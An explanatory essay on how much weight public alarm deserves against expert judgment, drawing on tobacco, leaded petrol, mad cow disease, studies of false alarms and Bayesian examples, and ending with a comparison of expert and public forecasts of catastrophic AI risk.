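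The campaigners were also not typical of the public. Nobody surveyed a representative sample in 1900, but sales give some idea of what people thought. *Early life exposure to cigarette smoking and adult and old-age male mortality* reports that cigarette consumption per person in the United States rose almost continuously from the 1910s to the 1960s. The British article *Tobacco Next?* (1920) dismissed the idea of prohibiting tobacco as the latest craze. Someone who moved towards the average citizen's view in those years would have become less worried about tobacco.

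A few laypeople came closer to the truth. In 1928 Robert Imray, a Queensland sawmill owner, petitioned the Australian prime minister because he believed that the new manufactured cigarettes were linked to cancer. *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60* describes the petition, as well as warnings about tobacco and cancer in two newspapers from 1933. One of the newspapers was repeating the views of a French pathologist, Charles Imbert. Imray's own reasons are unclear, and a prime minister who received many petitions about the causes of cancer would have had no way to tell that this one was correct.

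### How researchers linked smoking to lung cancer

Deaths from lung cancer rose steeply in the early 20th century, especially among men in cities. Many researchers thought that doctors had simply become better at diagnosing it, or that car exhaust was to blame, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*. In 1939 and 1943, German researchers compared the smoking histories of lung cancer patients with those of healthy people, but few English-speaking scientists cited the results until much later. The American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper on the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939.

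Two larger studies followed in 1950, by Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain. Both used the case-control method, in which researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Doll and Hill interviewed 649 men with lung cancer and 649 male patients with other illnesses. Two of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times higher for the men with cancer (647 to 2, compared with 622 to 27). Because almost all the men in both groups smoked, a layperson who knew one man with lung cancer and one without would usually have seen two smokers, which would not have revealed the link.

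The public heard about this research quickly. Gallup found in January 1954 that 83% of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, and by June the figure was 90%. *Defendants' Written Direct Examination of W. Kip Viscusi*, an economist's testimony for the cigarette companies in a US government lawsuit, cites these polls and another from that year in which 70% said smoking was harmful. Cigarette consumption fell by 6% in 1954 and then recovered, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. In Britain, a pilot government survey in 1960 found that most people were aware of the association between smoking and lung cancer, according to *Medicine and the Public*.

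People can hear a claim without believing it. In 1954, only about four in ten Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1960 about half did. Doctors don't seem to have been far ahead. The historian Robert Proctor cites a 1960 American Cancer Society poll in which only a third of American doctors agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and 43% smoked regularly.

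Gallup's question used the phrase "one of the causes" and the doctors' poll used "a major cause". Someone could easily agree with the first and not the second, so the polls don't show that the public was ahead of the medical profession. Laypeople had also learned of the link from news reports of medical research. If they accepted it sooner than many doctors, it was because they were quicker to believe the epidemiologists, who study patterns of disease in populations.

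### The making of doubt

Some scientists honestly doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. The most distinguished was Ronald Fisher, who had invented many of the statistical methods the researchers used. He suggested that people might inherit both a taste for cigarettes and a tendency to lung cancer. Fisher was a pipe smoker and a paid consultant to British tobacco manufacturers, but his suggestion deserved an answer, and Jerome Cornfield and colleagues gave one in 1959. They showed that if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, and some hidden trait explains all of it, then the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

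The companies had a different aim from Fisher's. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco firms set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations adviser John W. Hill. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could fund sceptics, create controversy and reassure smokers. *The science of spin* calls this practice manufactured doubt and finds it in other industries, including asbestos and opioids.

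Manufactured doubt can distort a reader's picture of the experts without changing many experts' minds. Suppose 19 of every 20 epidemiologists are 95% sure that smoking causes lung cancer, and the other is only 20% sure. The average is 91%. If the tobacco industry gets newspapers to quote one scientist from each side, the average of the views readers see drops to 57.5%. Averaging that figure with public opinion won't correct the distortion, because the public reads the same newspapers. The reader needs to find out what most of the people who have studied the question think.

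In 1962 the US government drew up a list of scientists for the Surgeon General's advisory committee on smoking and let the tobacco industry, health organisations and federal agencies strike out any name. It also excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. The ten who remained reviewed thousands of papers and concluded in January 1964 that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer in men, and that the average male smoker had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk. An American study group had already called smoking an important health hazard in 1957, and Britain's Royal College of Physicians had blamed it for lung cancer in 1962.

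A reader in 1960 might have split the difference between the third of doctors who accepted that smoking was a major cause of cancer and the half of the public who accepted that it played some role, arriving at about 42%. Shares of people aren't probabilities, but even as a rough credence this was much too low for the evidence at the time. Most of the doctors polled didn't specialize in the causes of cancer, so their opinions counted for less than those of the few dozen people who had done the research.

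### Do smokers know the risk?

By the 1980s almost everyone accepted that smoking was dangerous, and a dispute began over whether people feared it too much. Viscusi analysed a national survey that asked how many of every 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43 overall and 37 among smokers. Viscusi put the true figure between 5 and 10. In court, he argued that for at least 20 years the public had believed smoking to be more hazardous than scientists estimate, and that smokers know the risks and act on that knowledge.

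Slovic, who testified for the government, thought this was badly wrong, and in *Rejoinder* (Slovic, 2000) he called Viscusi's methods deeply flawed, partly because they ignored optimism. People may believe that 37 of 100 smokers will get lung cancer and still believe they won't be among them. Other surveys support this, since smokers tend to rate their own risk below the average smoker's. Slovic also argued that young smokers think each cigarette is harmless and expect to quit before any damage is done, without appreciating how hard quitting is.

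Later research suggests that both men were partly right, because the answer depends on how one measures risk. The Association of American Universities describes a study which found that most Americans overestimate the difference between smokers' and non-smokers' chances of lung cancer, while the vast majority underestimate the ratio between them, known as the relative risk.

Someone can overestimate the difference in lung cancer risk between smokers and non-smokers while underestimating how many times as likely smokers are to get the disease. Suppose 10% of smokers and 0.5% of non-smokers get lung cancer, and a member of the public guesses 30% and 10%. The guess puts the difference at 20 percentage points instead of 9.5, and the ratio at 3 instead of 20. Averaging the guess with the true figures gives 20% and 5.25%, which still overstates the difference by more than half and puts the ratio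 at less than 4.

The choice of disease matters as well. In other surveys Viscusi reported, people thought smoking would kill about half of all smokers, and he compared this with a scientific estimate of 18% to 36%. But in 2004, Doll and colleagues published 50 years of results from a study of British doctors and found that smoking killed about half of those who kept it up. For lifelong smokers, the lay estimate of total deaths was about right, even though the one for lung cancer was several times too high. People seem to have had a general sense that smoking was very deadly and to have given a similar number whichever disease the interviewer mentioned.

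### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors and its partners began to promote tetraethyl lead, a liquid added to petrol to stop engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey fell violently ill. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died. Workers had also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey, where employees called one building the House of Butterflies because the men inside kept brushing away imaginary insects.

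Newspapers wrote about "looney gas", and New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the sale of leaded petrol. The workers had first-hand evidence before any official did. It showed that the concentrated additive could drive a man mad and kill him, but not what breathing small amounts of lead from exhaust for years would do to people, which was the question that mattered for everybody else.

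Scientists raised that question. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told a meeting of safety engineers in April 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed. The *New York Times* covered the speech, according to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* recounts Henderson's prediction that 999 of every 1,000 ordinary doctors would fail to recognise lead poisoning in someone who had inhaled it. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial poisons, agreed that the additive was dangerous. She had a medical degree from Michigan and further training in pathology and bacteriology in Germany and at Johns Hopkins, according to *Alice Hamilton*.

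At the Surgeon General's conference on 20 May 1925, company representatives and Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who became the industry's chief medical adviser, argued that nobody had shown that leaded petrol had harmed the public. Henderson and Hamilton thought the companies should have to show that it was safe. The US Bureau of Mines had already published reassuring tests of exhaust fumes, but General Motors had paid for them, and the additive's maker had a right to approve the results before publication.

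The companies suspended sales while a committee of seven scientists investigated. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers in two Ohio cities, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It added that its study was short, that widespread use might produce different conditions, and that the government should keep investigating. Sales resumed, but the government never funded the long study the committee had asked for. For the next four decades, most American research on the subject came from Kehoe's laboratory, which the industry financed.

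A reader in 1926 with no special knowledge of lead could have worked out that the committee's result was weak evidence of safety, just by asking whether the study could have detected the harm that Henderson described. Suppose the study had a 95% chance of finding nothing if leaded petrol was harmless. If leaded petrol did slow damage, a few months' work on 252 men might still have had an 80% chance of finding nothing. The result then multiplies the odds of harm by about 0.84, so a reader who began at 50% should have ended at 46%.

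Better measurement provided the proof. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, had to rid his laboratory of lead to work out the age of the Earth, and in the process discovered how widespread lead contamination was. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount in their bodies. Kehoe had treated the levels he found in people as normal, largely because he found them everywhere. In 1971 the National Research Council left Patterson off a panel on lead in the air.

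Expert opinion changed slowly even then. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in petrol in 1972, the official who wrote the proposal had trouble finding scientists who would support it in public, because it went against conventional wisdom. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* names Carl Shy, a physician at the agency, as one of the first to support it publicly. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children with more lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests, though none had obvious symptoms. Scientists with ties to the lead industry accused him of misconduct, but later inquiries did not find him guilty. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely matching the fall in lead sold in petrol.

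Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. By then the fuel had caused millions of premature deaths, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

The alarm of 1924 and 1925 was a lay judgment in the factories, but elsewhere people were reacting to reports of the workers' deaths and to Henderson's warnings. A reader who already knew about the deaths and the warnings would have counted the same evidence twice by treating the public's fear as further evidence. In this case the mistake would have brought the reader closer to the truth, but the same mistake would also make a false warning more convincing.

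A compromise on policy would have been more useful than settling on a probability between the two sides' estimates. The committee's request for a long study suited the evidence available in 1926 well. If the government had paid independent scientists to measure lead in people's blood every few years, it might have learned decades earlier that Henderson was right.

### Mad cow disease

Vets in Britain identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in the mid-1980s. It came from feeding cattle the ground-up remains of other animals. Scrapie, a related disease of sheep, had been common for more than 200 years, apparently without infecting people, and this was the main reason to think that beef was safe.

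In 1988 the government asked four scientists under the zoologist Richard Southwood to assess the danger of mad cow disease. None of them specialised in this family of diseases. They reported in February 1989 that the risk to humans appeared remote, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if they were wrong. The government banned the riskiest cattle organs from human food later that year. Ministers and officials kept quoting the word "remote" for years and mostly left out the warning.

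A few scientists dissented early. *Bovine spongiform encephalopathy and variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* cites a 1988 article on BSE by Holt and Phillips in the *British Medical Journal* and a 1990 paper by Stephen Dealler and Richard Lacey on the threat to humans. Lacey, a microbiologist at Leeds, became the best-known critic. He called for the slaughter of every infected herd and warned that Britain could lose a generation of people. A parliamentary committee dismissed his evidence in 1990 as a mixture of science and science fiction.

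Public alarm rose sharply in May 1990, when a Siamese cat in Bristol died of a disease similar to BSE. Beef sales fell, some schools stopped serving beef, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a burger on camera. Tilston, Sear and colleagues surveyed 252 consumers in 1991 and reported in *The Effect of BSE* (1992) that 31.3% had changed how much beef they ate during the scare, though fewer kept to the change as time passed.

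The cat's death was good evidence. Cats don't normally catch scrapie, so the death suggested that BSE could infect species that scrapie couldn't. Suppose a reader put the chance that BSE could infect humans at 1%, and thought an infected cat was five times as likely if BSE could infect humans as if it couldn't. The reader should then have raised that chance to 4.8%. But the experts knew about the cat too, so the public had no evidence that the experts lacked. The public's worry was also fading while the epidemic in cattle was still growing towards its 1992 peak, which *Variant CJD* puts at more than 37,000 cases.

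People began to worry again at the end of 1995, after several farmers and teenagers died of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), the human disease most like BSE, and a prominent neuropathologist advised people not to eat beef. Government scientists insisted there was no link. *British Suffer a Fear of Beef*, in the trade publication Meatingplace, reported that more than 1,000 schools took beef off the menu and called the reaction hysteria. It also reported that British beef consumption had already fallen from 44.2 pounds a person in 1987 to 34.1 pounds in 1995, though people may have had other reasons to eat less. By March 1996 about a third of British schools served no beef, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Beef Shunned Amid Disease Fears*.

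Some of the government's own advisers were worried too. John Collinge joined its expert committee that winter and heard in January 1996 that there had been five cases in extremely young people. In *Lessons of kuru research*, he recalls thinking that BSE was the likely cause and that the government should review its protections immediately. Not everyone on the committee agreed. Two months later there were ten cases, all with a new pattern of brain damage. According to Hansard (1996), the official record, the health secretary told Parliament on 20 March that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban on cattle organs. Laboratory work soon confirmed that the new disease, variant CJD, came from a BSE-like strain.

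The official inquiry under Lord Phillips, which reported in 2000, did not find that the government had lied. Officials believed the risk was remote, and they played down what they didn't know because they were afraid of causing an irrational scare. The 1996 announcement therefore struck many people as a betrayal. Enforcement was also poor. When government vets made surprise visits to slaughterhouses in 1995, they found faults in the handling of the banned organs at nearly half of them. Slaughterhouse workers could have reported this years earlier, and their reports would have been better evidence than shoppers' fears, however many shoppers were afraid.

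### How many people would die?

Once scientists knew that BSE could infect people, they had to estimate how many it would kill. John Pattison, who chaired the expert committee, said in 1996 that half a million deaths were conceivable. The first careful projections had extremely wide ranges. In 1997, Simon Cousens and colleagues estimated between 75 and 80,000 cases, and in 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues estimated between 63 and 136,000 deaths. The uncertainty came mainly from the incubation period, since ten early cases could begin an enormous epidemic if most infections took decades to show.

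By the end of 2023, Britain's CJD surveillance unit had identified 178 cases, 123 of them definite and 55 probable (NCJDRSU, 2025). Maddox (2025) gives the worldwide total as 233. The British figure was within the range of both projections, but very near the bottom. *Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease* suggests that the disease may not pass easily from cattle to humans, because a great many people ate infected beef and so few became ill.

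The toll could still rise a little. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* puts the chance of no further British cases at 48% and the chance of ten or more at about 5%. More people may carry the infection without symptoms. A survey described in *Estimation of the Exposure of the UK Population* found the abnormal protein in about 1 in 2,000 samples of appendix tissue, which would mean some 30,000 people in a population of 60 million. Later tests also found it in samples from before and after the main period of exposure, so BSE may not explain every positive sample.

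The people who raised the alarm were therefore right that beef could kill people, but they greatly overestimated how many it would kill. A compromise could have improved the official estimate of the first risk while making the estimate of deaths worse. Suppose an official in 1990 thought there was a 1% chance that BSE could infect humans, and the public thought 40%. Given what happened, the midpoint of 20.5% would have been a better estimate than the official's. But if the official also accepted that an epidemic would kill 500,000 people, the compromise would have raised the expected number of deaths from 5,000, already 28 times the actual toll, to 102,500.

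Averaging projections of the death toll wouldn't have worked much better. The midpoint between no deaths and 500,000 is 250,000, about 1,400 times the actual number. The geometric mean of the ends of the 1997 range is about 2,450, still about 14 times the actual number. Publishing the wide range was more honest than giving any single number, and the scientists who did so did better than both the officials who had reassured people and the critics who had predicted the loss of a generation.

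### Who had separate evidence?

Lay concern provided independent evidence when people had seen or felt something themselves. Smokers knew about their coughs, refinery workers about the men who went mad, and slaughterhouse workers about careless handling of cattle organs. But nobody could see lung cancer coming 30 years ahead, notice a child losing four IQ points, or tell an infected steak from a healthy one. The first good evidence of these slower and larger harms came from specialists, and anyone relying on the public would have received it late and second-hand.

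In the disputes over tobacco and lead, it was better to discount experts with a financial interest and give more weight to the others. A reader could have done this without knowing how things would turn out. The Bureau of Mines tests were suspect in 1924 because of who had paid for them and who could approve them. The tobacco committee was suspect in 1954 because cigarette companies had created it. A verdict of "not proven" from such a source is almost as likely when a product kills as when it doesn't, so it should hardly change anyone's mind.

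Money explains much less about mad cow disease. Southwood's group had no obvious financial reason to reassure anyone, though the agriculture ministry that acted on its advice was responsible for helping farmers as well as protecting consumers. The group relied on an analogy with scrapie that failed, and officials repeated its conclusion without mentioning its doubts. A careful reader would have gone back to the original report and asked specialists in these diseases. They would probably have said that the risk was low but nobody could rule it out, which would have justified a credence of several per cent and stricter inspection of slaughterhouses.

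Giving extra weight to dissenters in general doesn't solve the problem, because Fisher was a dissenter, as were Henderson and Lacey. Readers couldn't have relied on reputation to choose between them, since Fisher was the most eminent of them and the most wrong. It was more useful to ask what each claim predicted. Fisher's hidden trait had to be at least nine times as common in smokers as in nonsmokers, and nobody could find one. Henderson's slow poisoning would show up in people's blood, and it did around 1970, once chemists could measure small amounts of lead.

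These three hazards are also famous because they turned out to be real. Someone in 1925 or 1990 didn't know which scares would prove justified, and needed to know how often a similar level of public alarm had been unfounded.

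## How often has public alarm been false?

We cannot estimate how often public alarm has been false by looking only at tobacco, leaded petrol and mad cow disease, because the danger was real in all three cases.

A list of false alarms is just as easy to compile as a list of justified ones. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* covers scares over products such as saccharin, hair dye and fluoridated water. Someone who relied on this advocacy group's list would conclude that public alarm is always false.

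To learn how much weight public alarm deserves, a researcher would need a set of suspected hazards chosen before anyone knew which were real. The researcher could then compare the share of real hazards that alarmed the public with the share of harmless ones that did. Alarm is good evidence of danger if real hazards cause it much more often than harmless ones, but it is no evidence if both cause it equally often, however many alarms have proved correct. Nobody seems to have done the full comparison, but a few researchers have done parts of it.

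### Mazur's 31 warnings

In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book on technologies that had alarmed the American public. His team had found more than 200 such episodes since the Second World War and chosen 45 for close study. The team meant the 45 to be representative but didn't follow strict selection criteria, and it left out workplace hazards and routine accidents.

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Mazur judged 31 health warnings from Lawless's collection, dating from 1948 to 1971, using about 30 years of later knowledge. They included warnings about DDT, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He concluded that 18 (58%) were true and 13 were false. With so few cases, the long-run share of true warnings could plausibly be from about 41% to 74%.

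Mazur also looked for early signs that distinguished true warnings from false ones. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they did not appear amid news of other health threats. The amount of news coverage made no difference, nor did efforts by journalists or campaigners to hype the story.

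The finding about coverage matters most for splitting the difference. If false warnings get as much attention as true ones, we can't tell much about whether a warning is true from how many people have heard it and are worried.

These signs are only rough guides. The warning about DDT fits neither of the first two, according to a review of the book in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future. Rachel Carson wrote *Silent Spring* as a journalist and citizen, not as a research scientist, and her readers still remembered recent alarms over contaminated cranberries and the drug thalidomide. Mazur also derived the signs from the same 31 cases they are meant to explain, so they need testing on new ones.

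The sample has two larger gaps. All 31 warnings had already made the news, so they can't show how many real dangers alarmed nobody. A reviewer for the journal *Choice*, whom Mazur's publisher quotes, noted that no comparable study existed of unheeded warnings that later proved true. Lawless also left out workplace hazards, which include many of the cases in which laypeople have the best evidence, such as the poisoning of workers at the Bayway refinery.

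### A search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* began in 2001 with a volume of cases in which governments had acted too late. The editors also asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary action, but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner made a more thorough search for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the second volume (2013). They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms.

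They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't real. To check this, they used reviews by international scientific bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then individual studies. Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
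| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner started with cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, and 28 of the 88 came from the American Council on Science and Health's collection. The result of 4 false alarms in 88, or 5%, therefore shows that many of the critics' examples were poor, but not how often alarms in general are false.

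The standard of proof also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41% of the list.

Their standard for calling a risk real seems to have been looser. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had already reported the same four false alarms. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had labelled highly uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as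 proof of cause.

Whether an alarm counts as false depends a good deal on who classifies it. The 2013 list cites Mazur's book for seven of the alleged false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner didn't accept any of the seven. They classed two of them, mercury in fish and the flavour enhancer MSG, as real risks. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

The most serious problem for a reader choosing between experts and the public is that the definition covers only alarms that regulators acted on. When the public is frightened and the authorities see no danger, the authorities usually do nothing, so such a disagreement usually can't count as a false alarm even if the public was wrong.

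The public played little part in raising the four false alarms that did qualify. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. President Ford's scientific advisers voted unanimously for mass vaccination, and about 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came. A consumer group linked to the campaigner Ralph Nader was among the few sceptics, and thought everyone was being too alarmist. Scientists also raised the alarm about saccharin after it caused bladder cancer in rats, and agriculture officials wrongly expected a maize disease to be as destructive in 1971 as in 1970. The fourth alarm, over food irradiation, began with worrying results from animal studies, although consumers stayed wary long after the World Health Organization judged it safe in 1981.

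Epidemiologists disagree about how often their own alarms are false. In 2008 Paolo Boffetta and colleagues argued that their field was particularly prone to false positives. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* replies that they gave few examples and ignored the real dangers that studies miss.

### When residents raise the alarm

Reports of cancer clusters come closer to a record of lay judgment. People notice several cases of cancer in their neighbourhood, suspect a cause such as a landfill site, and call the health department. Individual residents are among the most frequent sources of these reports, according to *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations*, part of the guidelines on cancer clusters from the CDC, the US public health agency.

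*Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 official investigations from 1990 to 2011, which covered 567 suspected increases in cancer. Investigators confirmed 72 of these increases (13%). They linked three of the 72 to a suspected exposure, and only one investigation found a clear cause. The reports they investigated were also the more plausible ones, since health departments settle many inquiries by phone.

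An unconfirmed cluster isn't necessarily a false alarm, because a neighbourhood may have too few cases for even a real effect to stand out from chance. *Cancer Cluster Investigations* also notes that such investigations can't demonstrate causes. But even a confirmed cluster can be due to chance. Among the country's thousands of neighbourhoods, some will have unusually many cases through bad luck, and their residents are the ones who call to report a cluster.

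Workers' suspicions have a better record. Goodman and colleagues excluded workplace clusters from their count, but they describe clusters among people with the same job or an unusual shared exposure as perhaps the most informative. Their examples include mesothelioma, a rare cancer, in people who had worked with asbestos. A rare disease among people who share a heavy exposure is much harder to attribute to chance than several common cancers on one street.

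### Two alarms that failed and a danger that few feared

In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet*, suggesting a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Parents or doctors recalled the first signs of autism appearing within two weeks of vaccination. Vaccination rates fell in Britain, although health agencies there and elsewhere continued to recommend the vaccine. Large studies, including one of more than 500,000 Danish children, then found no link. Ten authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in 2004, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

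The parents may have remembered the timing correctly, but the timing was weak evidence that the vaccine caused autism. Suppose 600,000 children get the vaccine each year, 1 in 200 of them is autistic, and parents first notice the signs at some random point in the following year. About 115 families a year will notice them within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. The scare is also a reason not to rely too much on Mazur's signs, since it began when doctors at a London teaching hospital published in a leading journal.

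The fear of power lines also began with research. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near high-current wiring. In 2000 Anders Ahlbom and colleagues pooled nine later studies of magnetic fields and childhood leukaemia. They found no clear increase in risk for more than 99% of children, but about double the usual risk for the 0.8% with the highest exposure. Nobody has found a mechanism that would explain this increase, and it may be due to bias in who took part. Even if magnetic fields caused all of it, they would account for less than 1% of childhood leukaemia.

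The fear that power lines were a major cause of cancer was wrong, though a small effect remains possible. Mazur's publisher cites the link as a claim that research doesn't support, while Hansen and Tickner count electromagnetic fields among their uncertain cases.

Radon, a radioactive gas with no colour or smell, is the reverse case. It seeps out of the ground and collects in houses. Miners who breathed large amounts of it had high rates of lung cancer. In 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies of radon in ordinary homes and estimated that it caused about 9% of lung cancer deaths in Europe, mostly among smokers. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon causes about 21,000 deaths a year in the United States.

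EPA staff ranked radon among the worst environmental causes of cancer in 1987, but in polls at the time the public was much more worried about chemical waste. Radon is natural, goes unnoticed in familiar surroundings, and can't be blamed on a company. Splitting the difference would have lowered a well-founded estimate because the public wasn't afraid of radon.

### How far should alarm move a credence?

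Nobody has measured how often harmful and harmless additives alarm the public, so this example uses invented rates. Suppose experts give each of 10,000 additives a 1% chance of being harmful, and they are right on average. Suppose also that harmful additives alarm the public 60% of the time and harmless ones 30%.

| | Public alarmed | Public not alarmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
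| Harmless | 2,970 | 6,930 | 9,900 |
| Total | 3,030 | 6,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,030 additives that alarm the public, 60 (about 2%) are harmful. Alarm doubles the odds that an additive is harmful, from 1:99 to 2:99, because harmful additives cause alarm twice as often as harmless ones. A lack of alarm lowers the probability of harm from 1% to 0.57%.

If the alarmed public puts the risk at 20% and experts put it at 1%, the midpoint is 10.5%. That figure is justified only if alarm multiplies the experts' odds of harm by nearly 12. If 60% of harmful additives cause alarm, this requires that no more than about 5% of harmless ones do.

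Mazur's finding that 58% of warnings were true doesn't show that alarm is strong evidence of danger. With the invented rates of alarm, 60% for real hazards and 30% for false ones, 58% of alarms would be true if 41% of the suspected hazards were real. If 58% of them were real, 58% of alarms would be true even if alarm were unrelated to danger. The result depends on how dangerous the suspected hazards were to begin with, and most food additives are much safer than the products in a book of famous controversies.

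The rates also have to come from hazards that experts rated equally risky. Otherwise, real hazards may alarm the public more often only because experts warned people.

A more specific alarm can justify a much larger change. Suppose workers at the factory report a distinctive rash 60% of the time when an additive is harmful and 3% of the time when it is harmless. Their report multiplies the odds of harm by 20, which raises a 1% credence to about 17%, provided the experts haven't already taken the report into account.

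## What do experts and the public say about catastrophic AI risk, and who has been right so far?

The public is more worried than the experts in the additive example, but with AI, which group is more worried depends on the question. The best current comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts (AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists), superforecasters and members of the public.

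### The latest forecasts

The panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, produced the forecasts mentioned earlier. Experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with 70% from superforecasters and 35% from the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports that forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Experts and superforecasters thought that if it happens, it is as likely to happen by 2035 as later. The public members of the panel may not be typical, because most are unusually engaged participants from earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the US population.

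An event of that size would be far smaller than an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes more than 10% of all living people to die within five years. The panel's experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
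|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. The institute's summary gives no public median for the same question, so the 62% and 35% are the closest thing to a direct comparison.

Merging the 2% and the 10% into one overall estimate for 2100 requires a probability for each scenario. The panel's early surveys seemed to provide these probabilities, but the blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the question had asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 20% of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 20% for a scenario they consider impossible. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

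Experts also disagreed about how society would respond. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Others may share their view of the technology but estimate a much higher risk because they expect governments to react too late.

### What the polls measure

Opinion polls show more public alarm. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17% said advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity eventually, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned.

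None of this shows that the public is more worried than the experts. An AI researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call the risk moderate or significant and be very concerned about it. The poll results are also compatible with the panel's 35%, because the median person can still think that even a much smaller AI accident is unlikely by 2050 if 17% of people are almost certain of disaster.

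One poll used the word "likely", which is easier to translate into a probability. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. If "likely" means more than 50%, about a quarter of voters are far more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher. But only 6% of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. These pessimistic voters may feel that they can do nothing about the risk, or may be expressing a mood rather than a belief they would act on. The fact that the graduates' estimates fell sharply when the institute changed the response format suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

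The public expects AI to improve more slowly than experts do, yet is less hopeful about the results. In the panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, respondents forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Only 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

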